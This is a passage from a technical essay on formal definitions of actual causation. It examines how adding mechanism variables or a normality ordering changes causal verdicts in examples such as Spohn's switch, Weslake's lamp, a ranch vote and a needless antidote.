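(Halpern's printed equation for $E'$ ends in $S$ where it needs $\neg S$. As printed, the bulb would light with $A$ and $S$ on and $B$ off, which contradicts Spohn's equation.)

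The two equations for $C$ are equivalent because they agree for both values of $S$. If $S=0$, Spohn's equation reduces to $C=A$, and the new one reduces to $(B\land A)\lor(\neg B\land A)$, which is also $A$. If $S=1$, Spohn's equation reduces to $C=B$, and so does the new one, because $A\lor S$ is 1 and $E'$ is 0.

In this story it seems reasonable to call $A=1$ a cause. The bulb is lit through a branch that needs only $A$ or $S$, and both are on, much like the lightning and the match in the forest fire. $A=1$ is also a cause under the updated definition. With $S$ set to 0, $D'$ is 1 exactly when $A$ is 1, and returning $D'$ to its actual value of 1 only helps to keep the bulb lit. Under the modified definition, $A=1\land S=1$ is still a joint cause, because changing $A$ or $S$ alone doesn't turn $D'$ off.

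Spohn's equation also fits a third circuit, which is our own addition. Let $A$ be the mains supply. It lights the bulb unless a cut-out trips, which happens when $S$ is on and $B$ is off. An emergency supply takes over when the mains is off and $S$ and $B$ are both on:

$$P=A\land(B\lor\neg S),\qquad N=\neg A\land S\land B,\qquad C=P\lor N.$$

With $S=0$ this gives $C=A$, and with $S=1$ it gives $(A\land B)\lor(\neg A\land B)=B$, as before. When everything is on, the bulb runs on the mains. If we hold $N$ at 0 and turn $A$ off, the bulb goes out, so $A=1$ is a cause by itself under the modified definition, and therefore under the other two. $S=1$ is not a cause under any of them, because $S$ can help light the bulb only through the emergency supply, which never came on.

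| Mechanism variables added | $A=1$, original and updated | $A=1$, modified | $S=1$, original and updated | $S=1$, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | cause | part of a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| $D$, $E$ (two batteries) | not a cause | not a cause | cause | cause |
| $D'$, $E'$ ($B$ as the switch) | cause | part of a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| $P$, $N$ (mains and emergency) | cause | cause | not a cause | not a cause |

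$B=1$ is a but-for cause in every row, so no conservative extension can change its status. The equation alone determines almost nothing about the status of $A$ and $S$, but under the modified definition it guarantees that at least one of them remains a cause or part of one, because together they were a joint cause before any variable was added.

### Weslake's lamp

In an example by the philosopher Brad Weslake, a lamp $L$ has three switches, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each set to $-1$, 0 or 1. The lamp lights when at least two switches are in the same position. In the actual context, $A=1$ and $B=C=-1$, so the lamp is lit because $B$ and $C$ match, while $A$ matches neither.

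The updated definition still counts $A=1$ as a cause. With $B$ moved to 1 and $C$ left at $-1$, the lamp is lit if $A$ is 1, because $A$ matches $B$, and dark if $A$ is 0, because all three switches differ. If $B$ returns to $-1$, it matches $C$ and the lamp stays lit, so the second condition also holds.

But we can also describe the lamp as lighting whenever some position is empty. This is the same equation, because three switches leave one of the three positions empty exactly when at least two of them agree. On this description, $A$ did contribute. The lamp is lit because no switch stands at 0, and $A$ is one of the switches that could have stood there.

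Halpern represents the matching story with variables $TWO(i)$, which are 1 when at least two switches are in position $i$, and the empty-position story with variables $NOT(i)$, which are 1 when no switch is. In both models, the lamp is lit if any of the three new variables is 1. $A=1$ is a cause in the $NOT$ model but not in the $TWO$ model, where it could help light the lamp only through $TWO(1)$, which was 0.

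The modified definition gives the same verdict on each story, but its verdict without the extra variables is the opposite. With only the switches and the lamp in the model, $A=1$ is not part of any cause. Moving $B$ to 0 puts the three switches in three different positions, so $B=-1$ is a but-for cause, and by symmetry so is $C=-1$. A joint cause that paired $A$ with either of them would not be minimal. Adding the $TWO$ variables changes nothing. Adding the $NOT$ variables makes $A=1$ a cause by itself, because freezing $NOT(1)$ at 0 and moving $A$ to 0 turns the lamp off. The matching story therefore needs the extra variables under the updated definition, while the empty-position story needs them under the modified definition.

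### Five votes at a ranch

Glymour and colleagues (2010), in *Actual causation*, complain that philosophers test definitions against their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible examples, and that cases with more causes produce new puzzles. The fraction is tiny even with five voters. They can produce 32 patterns of yes and no votes, so there are $2^{32}$, or more than four billion, possible voting rules.

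Halpern takes one such rule from their paper. Five people on a ranch vote to stay at the campfire (0) or go on a round-up (1). Their votes are $A_1,\dots,A_5$, and the outcome is $O$.

1. The pair rule: if $A_1=A_2$, that shared vote is the outcome.
2. The dissenter rule: if voters 2 to 5 agree and voter 1 disagrees with them, voter 1's vote is the outcome.
3. Otherwise, the majority decides.

Voters 1 and 2 vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire. By the pair rule, $O=1$.

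In a model with only the votes and the outcome, $A_1=1$ is a but-for cause. If voter 1 had chosen the campfire, neither special rule would have applied, and the campfire would have won by four votes to one. Under the updated definition, the other four votes are also causes, including the three against the round-up. To see this for $A_3=0$, set $A_2$ to 0. Voter 1 is then alone against four, so the dissenter rule produces a round-up. If voter 3 switches to the round-up, the other four are no longer unanimous, and the campfire wins by three votes to two. When voter 2 returns to his actual vote, the pair rule produces the round-up again, as the second condition requires. Halpern notes that Glymour and colleagues list voters 1, 3, 4 and 5 as causes but overlook voter 2.

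Under the modified definition, $A_1=1$ is a cause by itself. $A_2=1$ forms a joint cause with each of $A_3=0$, $A_4=0$ and $A_5=0$, so all five votes are causes or parts of causes here too.

In the model, voting against the round-up oddly helped to cause it. Halpern attributes this to the missing rules and adds a variable for each one. $M_1$ is the outcome that the pair rule gives, or 2 if that rule does not apply. $M_2$ is defined the same way for the dissenter rule, and $M_3$ is the majority's choice. The outcome is the first of $M_1$ and $M_2$ that is not 2, or $M_3$ if both are 2. In the actual context, $M_1=1$, $M_2=2$ and $M_3=0$.

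The three campfire votes are then no longer causes under the updated definition. The witness for voter 3 relied on the dissenter rule, which did not actually apply. The witness fails if we return $M_2$ to 2, because the majority then chooses the campfire. These votes are no longer causes under the modified definition either, because they make no difference while the pair rule applies. Voter 2's vote becomes a cause by itself, because if we hold $M_2$ at 2 and change his vote, neither special rule applies and the majority chooses the campfire.

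Under the original definition, $A_3=0$ remains a cause in the model with the three rule variables, though with a stranger witness (this check is our own). In this witness, voter 1 chooses the campfire, voters 4 and 5 choose the round-up, and $M_3$ is set to 1. If voter 3 also chooses the round-up, voters 2 to 5 are unanimous, so the dissenter rule gives the decision to voter 1 and the outcome is the campfire. If voter 3 chooses the campfire, those four are no longer unanimous, and $M_3=1$ makes the outcome the round-up. It stays the round-up even if any of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values. The witness fails under the updated definition because the outcome must also survive when only voter 1's change is kept, and the campfire then has four of the five votes. Halpern's repair therefore depends on the stricter second condition, whereas his repair of Spohn's switch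 does not.

The same outcomes also follow from a different set of bylaws. Let $k$ be the number of round-up votes among voters 3 to 5. In this version, the round-up wins if either of two conditions holds:

- voter 1 wants it, except when voter 2 is against it and $k=1$;
- voter 2 wants it, voter 1 is against it, and $k=2$.

If voters 1 and 2 agree, the outcome is their shared vote under both sets of bylaws. If only voter 1 wants the round-up, it passes under the old rules when $k=0$ (by the dissenter rule) and when $k$ is 2 or 3 (by majority), but not when $k=1$. If only voter 2 wants it, it passes under the old rules only when $k=2$, because there are too few votes when $k$ is 0 or 1, and voter 1 can block it under the dissenter rule when $k=3$. The new conditions give the same result in every case.

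With one variable for each of these two conditions, all five votes are causes under the updated definition. Under the modified definition, the verdicts are again the same as in the model without rule variables. Voter 3's campfire vote is now part of the condition that produced the round-up, since that condition depends on how many of voters 3, 4 and 5 want to go. Counting that vote as a cause seems less strange here, although the new bylaws are so contrived that few people will have firm intuitions about them.

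### Hall's recoding: replacing a variable

The previous examples keep every old variable and add new ones. Ned Hall published a case in 2007 in which a modeller replaces a variable, and the result looks much worse. Halpern's simplified version starts with four variables. The context determines $A$ and $D$, both 1, and the equations are

$$B=A,\qquad E=D.$$

$A=1$ is a cause of $B=1$, and $D=1$ is a cause of $E=1$. $D$ has no influence on $B$.

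Now drop $A$ and introduce $X$, which the context sets to 1 if $A$ and $D$ would have agreed and to 0 otherwise. No information about the possible contexts is lost, because $A$ was 1 exactly when $X=D$. So we can write

$$B=1\ \text{ if and only if }\ X=D,\qquad E=D.$$

In the actual context $X=D=1$, so $B=1$ as before. But if we set $D$ to 0 and leave $X$ at 1, the two differ, so $B$ becomes 0. $D=1$ is now a but-for cause of $B=1$, so it is a cause under all three definitions.

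The new model is not a conservative extension of the old one, because it lacks the variable $A$. The two models also differ on the variables they share. If we set $D$ to 0, $B$ stays at 1 in the old model but drops to 0 in the new one. The change in $D$'s status is enough to show that the extension isn't conservative, since conservative extensions never change but-for verdicts. One can add $X$ conservatively by keeping $A$ and the equation $B=A$, and letting $X$ be 1 when $A$ and $D$ agree. Setting $D$ to 0 then changes $X$ and $E$ but not $B$, so $D=1$ is not a cause of $B=1$.

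The recoded model agrees with the old one about what we would observe in each context, but differs about what happens when someone intervenes. In the new model, the context determines $X$, and $D$ has no effect on it. Changing $D$ while $X$ stays the same therefore amounts to changing $A$ as well.

Hall calls the new verdict "plainly silly", and adds that relativizing causal claims to a model does not make it look less silly. Halpern disagrees, and uses a poll to explain why. Let $B=1$ mean that the pollsters record Betty as preferring the Democrats, and let $E=1$ mean the same for Edward. In one version, Alice asks Betty and David asks Edward, and each reports truthfully. This is the old model, in which David's report has no effect on Betty's record. In the other version, nobody asks Betty. Xavier talks to Carol, who knows only whether Betty and Edward have the same preference, and she tells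 him that they do. David reports that Edward prefers the Democrats, so the tabulator infers that Betty does too. If David had reported that Edward preferred the Republicans, the tabulator would have recorded the same preference for Betty, so David's report is clearly a cause of Betty's record.

Halpern's reply is right about the second poll, but the recoded model still misdescribes the first. It implies that a different report from David would have changed Betty's record, which is false. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* itself insists that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. So Hall and Halpern can both be right, because the verdict is silly for Alice and David but sensible for Xavier and David. Anyone who can change David's report can find out which poll is taking place.

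For the switch, the lamp and the ranch vote, every intervention on the old variables has the same result in both stories. Only an intervention on the added variables can distinguish the two stories, so it is important to know whether those variables stand for anything.

### Whether a mechanism variable has to be something one can touch

Halpern acknowledges that an engineer could build Spohn's circuit from two batteries, a switch and a bulb, none of which corresponds to $D$ or $E$. He calls such variables "structuring" variables because they help people structure a causal story, and he considers the lamp's $TWO$ and $NOT$ variables meaningful even without a physical counterpart.

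Halpern adds a condition without which mechanism variables would be little more than a way to record the verdict one prefers. $D$ must not be shorthand for "$A$ is on and $S$ is off", a point he credits Hitchcock with stressing. If it were, setting $D$ to 0 while $A=1$ and $S=0$ would be a contradiction, and the definitions rely on such settings. Anyone who adds a variable to a model must accept that it is possible to intervene on it. For $D$, Halpern suggests a faulty connection, where the switch points to battery $A$ and the battery works, but no current gets through.

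The commitment gives the three circuits different testable consequences (the test is our own). Suppose one of them is sealed in a box with $A=B=S=1$ and the bulb lit. An electrician disables whichever branch is not carrying current, which holds its variable at the actual value of 0, and then turns $S$ off. The bulb goes dark in the two-battery circuit, because the connection from $A$ no longer works, but stays lit in the other two. If she turns $S$ back on and turns $A$ off instead, the bulb goes dark only in the circuit with the mains supply. The modified definition uses these interventions as witnesses, so anyone who can open the box can check the verdicts in the table.

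This answers the objection for circuits and suggests that Halpern conceded too much. If the connection can be faulty, then $D$ does have a physical counterpart, the current through that connection.

The counterpart is easier to see in a railway example from *Actual causation and the art of modeling*. An engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right one, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The paper recommends variables for whether each track is blocked. Let $A$ mean that the right track is clear, $B$ that the left track is clear, $S$ that the engineer throws the switch, and $C$ that the train arrives. The equation for $C$ is then the same as Spohn's, though the paper does not draw the connection. Under the updated definition, the clear track that the train never used counts as a cause of its arrival. It no longer does once the model includes $D$,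 which means that the train gets through on the right, and $E$, which means that it gets through on the left.

The paper expresses a reservation about using $D$ and $E$ to represent which track the train is on, because setting both to 1 would put the train on two tracks at once, which is impossible. This doesn't affect the verdicts here, since none of the witnesses that establish a cause needs that setting. A more serious difficulty is that adding $D$ and $E$ makes $S=1$ a cause by itself under the modified definition. That verdict fits the light bulb, but many people would deny that throwing the switch caused the train to arrive, and the paper looks for a way to block it.

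The ranch model commits us to interventions on the rules. Setting $M_1$ to 2 means that nobody applies the pair rule although voters 1 and 2 agree, and setting it to 1 means acting as if both had voted for the round-up whether or not they did. A forgetful or dishonest chairman could do either. But suppose that the ranch hands follow neither set of bylaws and simply look up the result in a printed table of all 32 vote patterns. A modeller could add one variable for each line of the table, with $O=1$ if the ranch hands apply any line that lists a round-up. If we hold the variables for the unused lines at 0, changing any single vote means that the line actually used no longer applies, so there is no round-up. Each of the five votes is then a cause by itself under all three definitions (again our own calculation). The same would be true of a sixth vote that never affects the result, provided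 that the table had a column for it.

Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour, reviewing Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, distinguish mechanical cases, where it is settled what an intervention on each component would do, from cases in law and everyday life, where judgements can vary with how people describe the events. Spohn's circuit is a mechanical case, so a dispute over its mechanism variables is a dispute about how it is wired. The ranch vote is mechanical only if someone actually applies the rules one after another. If the ranch hands know only which votes lead to which outcome, there is no fact about which bylaws they followed, and a modeller who adds $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ is choosing the verdict on voter 3.

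## The unfired gun and the needless antidote: add a variable or change the definition

Halpern answered the objections about the switch, the lamp and the ranch by adding variables to the model and keeping the updated definition. In two earlier cases, theorists changed the definition instead. Halpern and Pearl replaced the original definition with the updated one in response to a story about an unfired gun. A story about a needless antidote led Halpern, later joined by Hitchcock, to supplement the definition with a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. In both stories, adding one variable to the model would have given the same verdict on the disputed event.

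### A loaded gun that nobody fires

In the example by Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own gun:

$$D=(A\land B)\lor C.$$

A loads B's gun ($A=1$), B does not shoot ($B=0$), C shoots ($C=1$), and the prisoner dies. C's shot is a but-for cause of the death. Loading B's gun seems irrelevant because nobody fired it.

Under the original definition, $A=1$ is still a cause. Take $\vec W=\{B,C\}$, with $B$ set to 1 and $C$ to 0. In this contingency B shoots and C does not, so the prisoner dies if and only if A has loaded the gun. Both conditions hold, and there are no intermediate variables to reset.

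The updated definition also requires the prisoner to die even if we keep only some of the witness's changes. If we keep $C=0$ and let $B$ follow its own equation, B does not shoot and the prisoner lives, so the witness fails. No other witness works, because the death depends on $A$ only when $B=1$ and $C=0$. The objection to the original definition is therefore that A counts as a cause only if we suppose a shot that B never fired.

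We can get the same verdict by leaving the original definition alone and adding a variable for a shot from B's loaded gun:

$$E=A\land B,\qquad D=E\lor C.$$

Substituting the equation for $E$ gives the old equation for $D$, so the extension is conservative. $E$ is actually 0, and $A$ can affect the prisoner only through $E$, so $A=1$ is not a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw was not. The old witness, for instance, now fails because returning $E$ to 0 saves the prisoner even though A has loaded the gun. (Halpern states this result for $B=0$, but the disputed event is $A=1$. $B=0$ is not a cause even without $E$, because a shot from B could only have helped to kill the prisoner.)

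The modified definition gives this verdict without $E$. It lets us hold $B$ only at 0, where loading the gun has no effect, and $A=1$ can't be part of a joint cause with $C=1$ because $C=1$ is a cause by itself.

### One new variable for each witness

Halpern's Theorem 4.4 generalizes the repair. If $X=x$ is a cause of $Y=y$ under the original definition but not under the updated one, then the model has a conservative extension in which $X=x$ is not a cause under the original definition either.

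The proof removes one witness at a time. Let the witness set $\vec W$ to $\vec w$ and change $X$ from $x$ to $x'$. Halpern adds a variable $N$, which is 1 if $X=x$ and $\vec W=\vec w$, and 0 otherwise. The equation for $Y$ stays the same except in two cases, in both of which $\vec W=\vec w$ and the remaining old variables have the values that follow from the settings of $X$ and $\vec W$:

- if $X=x$ but $N=0$, then $Y$ takes a value other than $y$;
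- if $X=x'$ but $N=1$, then $Y=y$.

In each case, $N$ has a value that contradicts its equation. Only an intervention on $N$ can give it such a value, so interventions on the old variables have the same results as before, and the extension is conservative.

In the actual context, $N$ is 0. If it were 1, $\vec W$ would actually have the values $\vec w$, and a witness that leaves $\vec W$ at its actual values also satisfies the updated definition, contrary to what we supposed. The old witness fails in the new model whether we leave $N$ out of $\vec W$, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1. If we leave it out, the second condition lets us reset it to 0, and the outcome does not occur even though $X=x$. Holding $N$ at 0 has the same effect. If we hold $N$ at 1, the outcome occurs even when $X=x'$, so it no longer depends on $X$.

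Other witnesses may remain, but Halpern shows that adding $N$ creates no new ones. If we remove $N$ from any witness in the larger model, the result is still a witness there and was already one in the old model. A model with finitely many variables and values has only finitely many witnesses, so repeating the construction eventually eliminates them all.

The prisoner example has only one witness to eliminate, and $N$ is 1 when A loads, B shoots and C does not. Halpern notes that $N$ is almost the same as $E$, except that $E$ is also 1 when all three act. The equations for $D$ also differ, because in Halpern's construction $D$ ignores $N$ outside the two special cases. For example, if neither B nor C shoots, setting $E$ to 1 kills the prisoner, but setting $N$ to 1 does nothing (our own check). It is easy to describe an intervention on $E$, since a loaded gun can go off by accident, but hard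 to describe one on $N$.

The problem is worse in the ranch vote. With the three rule variables in the model, voter 3's campfire vote was still a cause under the original definition but not under the updated one, so the theorem guarantees that adding more variables can disqualify it. For the witness described earlier, the new variable would be 1 exactly when voters 1 and 3 choose the campfire, voters 4 and 5 choose the round-up, and the majority's choice is the round-up. No bylaw mentions this combination, so the only reason to include the variable is that it removes an unwanted cause.

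The theorem also covers only one candidate cause, one outcome and one context at a time, so it does not guarantee a single enlarged model in which the original definition agrees with the updated one for every combination of cause, outcome and context.

Halpern lists some advantages of returning to the original definition. Its causes are always single events, and when every variable has two values, deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The same task appears to be harder under the updated definition. However, the construction that adds variables may need a new one for every witness. The standard examples have only one or two witnesses, but Halpern could not prove a useful bound on the number in general.

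Adding variables is also hard to automate. Halpern cites work by Beer and colleagues on finding the causes of software errors, in which the program's specification determines the variables. Some of their examples need the updated definition to give the intuitive answer. A program using the original definition would have to add suitable variables, and nobody has a general method for finding natural ones. Theorem 4.4 gives a mechanical procedure for adding variables, but it requires knowing which causes to remove, which one learns by applying the updated definition.

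### The fish doorbell

Engineers face the same choice of variables when they draw fault trees, which break down a system failure into combinations of component failures. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, apply all three definitions to such trees. Their main example is a lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see a fish, and the operator can also watch the camera directly. The lock fails to open ($LF=1$) if the electricity fails ($EF=1$), or if the public and the operator both fail to notice the fish ($PF=OF=1$):

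$$LF=EF\lor(PF\land OF).$$

This equation is the same as the prisoner's, with different variable names. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is paying attention. Under the original definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock's failure because of the contingency in which the power is on and the operator is inattentive. If we add a variable for a failed alert, $AF=PF\land OF$, with $LF=EF\lor AF$, the public's failure is no longer a cause, even though the same combinations of failures keep the lock shut.

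It matters which variable we add. Caltais and colleagues also give a second tree with the same failure conditions, in which the public's failure is still a cause under the original definition. The following equations, which we chose ourselves, have this effect:

$$G=EF\lor PF,\qquad H=EF\lor OF,\qquad LF=G\land H.$$

Here the actual values of $G$ and $H$ are both 1. In the contingency where the power is on and the operator is inattentive, the lock still fails exactly when the public does, and resetting $G$ or $H$ to 1 doesn't prevent the failure.

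| Variables added to the doorbell model | $PF=1$, original | $PF=1$, updated | $PF=1$, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| $AF$ | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| $G$ and $H$ | cause | not a cause | not a cause |

Caltais and colleagues prove a general result that explains the first column. Under the original definition, a component's failure is a cause of the system's failure only if an unbroken chain of failed gates connects the two. Such a chain is also sufficient unless an "and" gate and an "or" gate on it share an input, which happens in only 10 of the 54 real-world trees they consider. $AF$ breaks the chain from the public to the lock because the alert did not fail, whereas $G$ leaves it intact. The updated definition also requires that the system still fail if we switch off every other input to the "or" gates on the chain. The public's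 failure doesn't meet this requirement in either tree, because the lock opens once the power is back on.

Under the modified definition, the verdicts on component failures depend only on which combinations of failures bring down the system, not on how the engineer arranges the gates. This is because fault trees contain "and" and "or" but no "not" (this short argument is our own). If we undo a component's failure, no other variable can go from 0 to 1. Freezing a variable at 0 changes nothing, since it would have stayed at 0 anyway, and freezing one at 1 can only help the system fail, so frozen variables never help to produce a witness. In the rock-throwing and battery examples, the variables that changed verdicts under the modified definition, such as $BH=BT\land\neg SH$, all depended on a "not".

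Engineers usually treat two trees as equivalent if the same combinations of failures bring down the system. Caltais and colleagues see no fault in a definition that distinguishes between them, because a gate stands for a real event that could happen for reasons the engineer overlooked. That defence is plausible for $AF$, since an alert could fail because of a broken loudspeaker even if everyone noticed the fish. But they also describe a tree in which a component counts as a cause under the original and updated definitions even though its failure never affects the system. This can't happen under the modified definition, which I think is a considerable advantage for someone investigating an accident.

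### An antidote to a poison that was never added

An assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote, which would have neutralized the poison if there had been any. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Hitchcock published this story in 2007, adapting an example by Eric Hiddleston. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

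Let $A=1$ mean that the assassin doesn't add the poison, $B=1$ that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and $VS=1$ that the victim survives. Either is enough for survival:

$$VS=A\lor B,\qquad A=B=1.$$

This model has the same structure as the coarse rock-throwing model, with the assassin's restraint in place of Suzy's throw and the antidote in place of Billy's, so the verdicts must be the same. The antidote is a cause under the original and updated definitions, because the victim's survival depends on it in the contingency where the coffee is poisoned. Under the modified definition, the restraint and the antidote are a joint cause. Halpern wrote in 2015 that counting the antidote as part of a cause is not so unreasonable, since the victim would have died if the assassin had added the poison and the bodyguard had not added the antidote, but he acknowledged that intuitions may differ.

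Now add a variable for a chemical reaction that neutralizes the poison:

$$PN=\neg A\land B,\qquad VS=A\lor PN.$$

The victim survives if there was no poison or if the antidote neutralized it. No reaction took place, so the actual value of $PN$ is 0. Apart from the names, this is the rock-throwing model with only $BH$ added, so the extension is conservative and the verdicts are the same as in that model.

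Under the updated definition, the antidote is not a cause, because the victim dies despite the antidote when the coffee is poisoned and $PN$ is returned to 0. Under the modified definition, holding $PN$ at 0 makes the assassin's restraint a cause by itself, so the antidote is no longer part of a joint cause.

This gives the desired verdict on the antidote, but not on the assassin. Halpern reports that people do not regard the assassin's restraint as a cause of the victim's survival either. Under the updated definition, the restraint is a cause with or without $PN$. Under the modified definition, it was only part of a cause before we added $PN$, and now it is a cause.

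### Ranking worlds by normality

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) deal with the story without adding a variable. They call it an instance of the problem of isomorphism, in which two stories have equations of the same form but require different causal verdicts. They add a ranking to tell such stories apart.

Here, a world assigns a value to every endogenous variable, whether or not the values obey the equations. A normality ordering $\succeq$ compares worlds, and $s\succeq s'$ means that $s$ is at least as normal as $s'$. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if $s\succeq s'$ and $s'\succeq s''$, then $s\succeq s''$. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

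"Normal" can mean statistically common, or in line with a law, a moral rule or the proper working of a machine. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a rough way to order worlds by normality, based on the typical values of individual variables. One world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are usually incomparable.

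The ordering restricts which witnesses count. Let $s_{\vec u}$ be the actual world, and let the witness world be the one that results from changing the candidate cause and setting $\vec W$ as the witness requires. Halpern and Hitchcock add to the first condition of AC2 that

$$s_{\vec X\leftarrow\vec x',\,\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\,\vec u}\ \succeq\ s_{\vec u}.$$

A witness world must be at least as normal as the actual one. The motivation is a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people imagining how an event might not have happened tend to undo what was exceptional and leave the routine parts alone.

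In the antidote story, people typically add neither poison nor antidote to coffee. The actual world contains antidote and no poison. The witness world is more typical in lacking antidote but less typical in containing poison. The two worlds are incomparable in normality, so the witness doesn't count. The same world is the witness for the assassin's restraint and, under the modified definition, for the joint cause, so neither the antidote nor the restraint is a cause, or part of one, under any of the three definitions. In the coarse rock-throwing model, by contrast, nobody throws a rock in the witness world. If throwing rocks at bottles is atypical, this world is more normal than the actual one, and the throws remain causes.

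We can add $PN$ and also use the normality ordering. Every witness for the assassin's restraint then still has poison in the coffee, so none is at least as normal as the actual world (we calculated the last row of the table ourselves).

| Antidote story | Antidote ($B=1$), original and updated | Antidote, modified | No poison ($A=1$), original and updated | No poison, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
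| Equation only | cause | part of a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| $PN$ added | not a cause | not a cause | cause | cause |
| Normality ordering, no $PN$ | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| $PN$ and normality ordering | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

### Whether better models make normality unnecessary

The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer think the ordering is unnecessary. According to Fischer's summary of their argument in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, two stories seem to share a model only because one of the models represents its story badly. Their remedy is to choose better variables, following rules for good models that people accept for other reasons.

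The antidote example is strong evidence for their view. $PN$ corresponds to a chemical reaction that either happened or did not, and even Halpern and Hitchcock call the model with $PN$ "arguably preferable" in a footnote. The ordering gives the right answer for a less convincing reason. Halpern asks whether we would feel differently in a world where poisoning was common or accepted. If poison in coffee were typical and antidote were not, the witness world would be more normal than the actual one, and the ordering would no longer prevent the antidote from being a cause. But the antidote would still have had no poison to neutralize, and with $PN$ in the model it is not a cause however common poisoning is.

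Halpern replies to Blanchard and Schaffer that nobody has proved a counterpart of Theorem 4.4 for normality, and that there may be cases that no number of added variables can handle. Results from earlier sections show that conservative extensions cannot handle some cases (these derivations are our own). The assassin's restraint and the antidote are a joint cause under the modified definition. In every conservative extension, at least one of them is therefore a cause or part of one under that definition, and so also a cause under the other two. The normality ordering rules out both events as causes, which no conservative extension can do.

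A modeller could also exclude both by making the assassin's decision exogenous. The victim would then survive whatever the bodyguard did, and the decision could not be a cause because it would no longer be endogenous. Halpern considers this option for voters with firm preferences and calls it "somewhat draconian". It prevents the modeller from asking whether the assassin's decision mattered.

A variation on the story is harder for Blanchard and Schaffer. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One adds the antidote, and the other adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is in the drink. Let $K$ stand for the antidote and $P$ for the poison:

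$$P=K,\qquad VS=K\lor\neg P,\qquad K=P=1.$$

Most people, though by no means all, deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, because the antidote also brought about the only threat. But if we hold $P$ at its actual value of 1 and set $K$ to 0, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause by itself under the modified definition. Single-event causes remain causes in every conservative extension, so adding a variable can't change this verdict unless it also changes what the model implies about the drink.

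Halpern and Hitchcock use the ordering here, but the result depends on what we describe as typical. If $K$ and $P$ are both typically 0, the witness world has one atypical event, the poison, while the actual world has two. The witness world is then more normal, so the antidote remains a cause. If we instead say that the second bodyguard typically waits for the antidote, the witness world breaks this pattern. It is then no longer at least as normal as the actual world, so the antidote is not a cause. The ordering can express the common verdict but hardly explains it, since both descriptions of what is typical seem reasonable.

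The strongest evidence that normality plays a role comes from experiments on but-for causes, whose status no conservative extension can change. In a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her without one when she needs it. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. The problem would not have arisen if either of them had left a pen, so both acts are but-for causes. Yet when Sytsma, Livengood and Rose asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each person caused the problem, the average was 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When the professor was also allowed to take pens, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

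Halpern and Hitchcock can account for this by ranking causes by their most normal witness. A world in which the professor obeys the rule is more normal than one in which the assistant doesn't do something permitted, so the professor's act is the better cause. A defender of the equations can reply that both acts are equally causes, and that people mention the one they find more blameworthy or informative. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the standard view. They agree with it that the equations are objective and that practical interests influence which causes people mention, and disagree with it only about whether those interests also help determine what counts as an actual cause.

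Fischer defends the ordering by arguing that it helps clarify disagreements about causes. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a neighbour does not water someone's flowers during a hot spell, and the flowers die. People who accept the same equation still disagree about whether the neighbour's omission was a cause, and the ordering could show why. If one person treats omissions as always normal, while another thinks this neighbour was supposed to water the flowers because she had promised to, their orderings differ on whether her omission was normal. Adding a variable for the promise would include it in the model but would not settle whether breaking it makes the omission a cause.

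## A sequence of models in which the verdict never settles

Billy's throw went from cause to non-cause and back as variables were added to the model. Under the updated definition, such reversals may never stop, however much detail is added. Halpern's Theorem 6.1 gives an infinite sequence of models $M_0,M_1,M_2,\dots$, each a conservative extension of the one before, such that "$A=1$ is a cause of $B=1$" is false in $M_0$, true in $M_1$, false in $M_2$, and so on.

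### A magnet, a door and a bolt

We illustrate the first two models with our own story. An electromagnet is switched on ($A=1$) and a door stays shut ($B=1$). There is one exogenous variable, $U$. In the context where $U=1$, the variables $A$ and $B$ and every variable added later have the value 1, and all the verdicts below are about this context. In the other context they are all 0, and $B$ stays at 0 however we set the other variables, so the models give the same verdicts.

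In $M_0$, $B$ is 1 whatever $A$ is. Turning off the magnet does not open the door, and there is no other variable to hold fixed, so $A=1$ is not a cause of $B=1$ under any of the three definitions.

The door stays shut without the magnet because it is also bolted. $M_1$ adds a variable $X_1$ for the bolt, and the door now opens only if the magnet is off and the bolt is drawn:

$$B=0\ \text{ if and only if }\ A=X_1=0.$$

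The extension is conservative because, if we switch the magnet on or off and leave the bolt alone, $X_1$ is 1 and the door stays shut, as in $M_0$. But the magnet is now a cause under the updated definition, with a witness that sets $X_1$ to 0. With the bolt drawn, the door opens if the magnet is off and stays shut if the magnet is on. The door also stays shut if the magnet is on and the bolt returns to its place.

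$M_1$ has the same equation as the disjunctive fire, $B=A\lor X_1$. Calling the magnet a cause seems reasonable if it and the bolt are both holding the door. The bolt was in place in $M_0$ too, but only as part of the background, so no witness could set it to open.

### Blocking the witness and supplying a new one

$M_2$ adds a variable $Y_1$ that copies the bolt, so $Y_1=X_1$, and changes the equation for the door. $B$ is now 0 in exactly two cases:

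- $A=0$ and $X_1=Y_1=0$;
- $A=1$ and $X_1\neq Y_1$.

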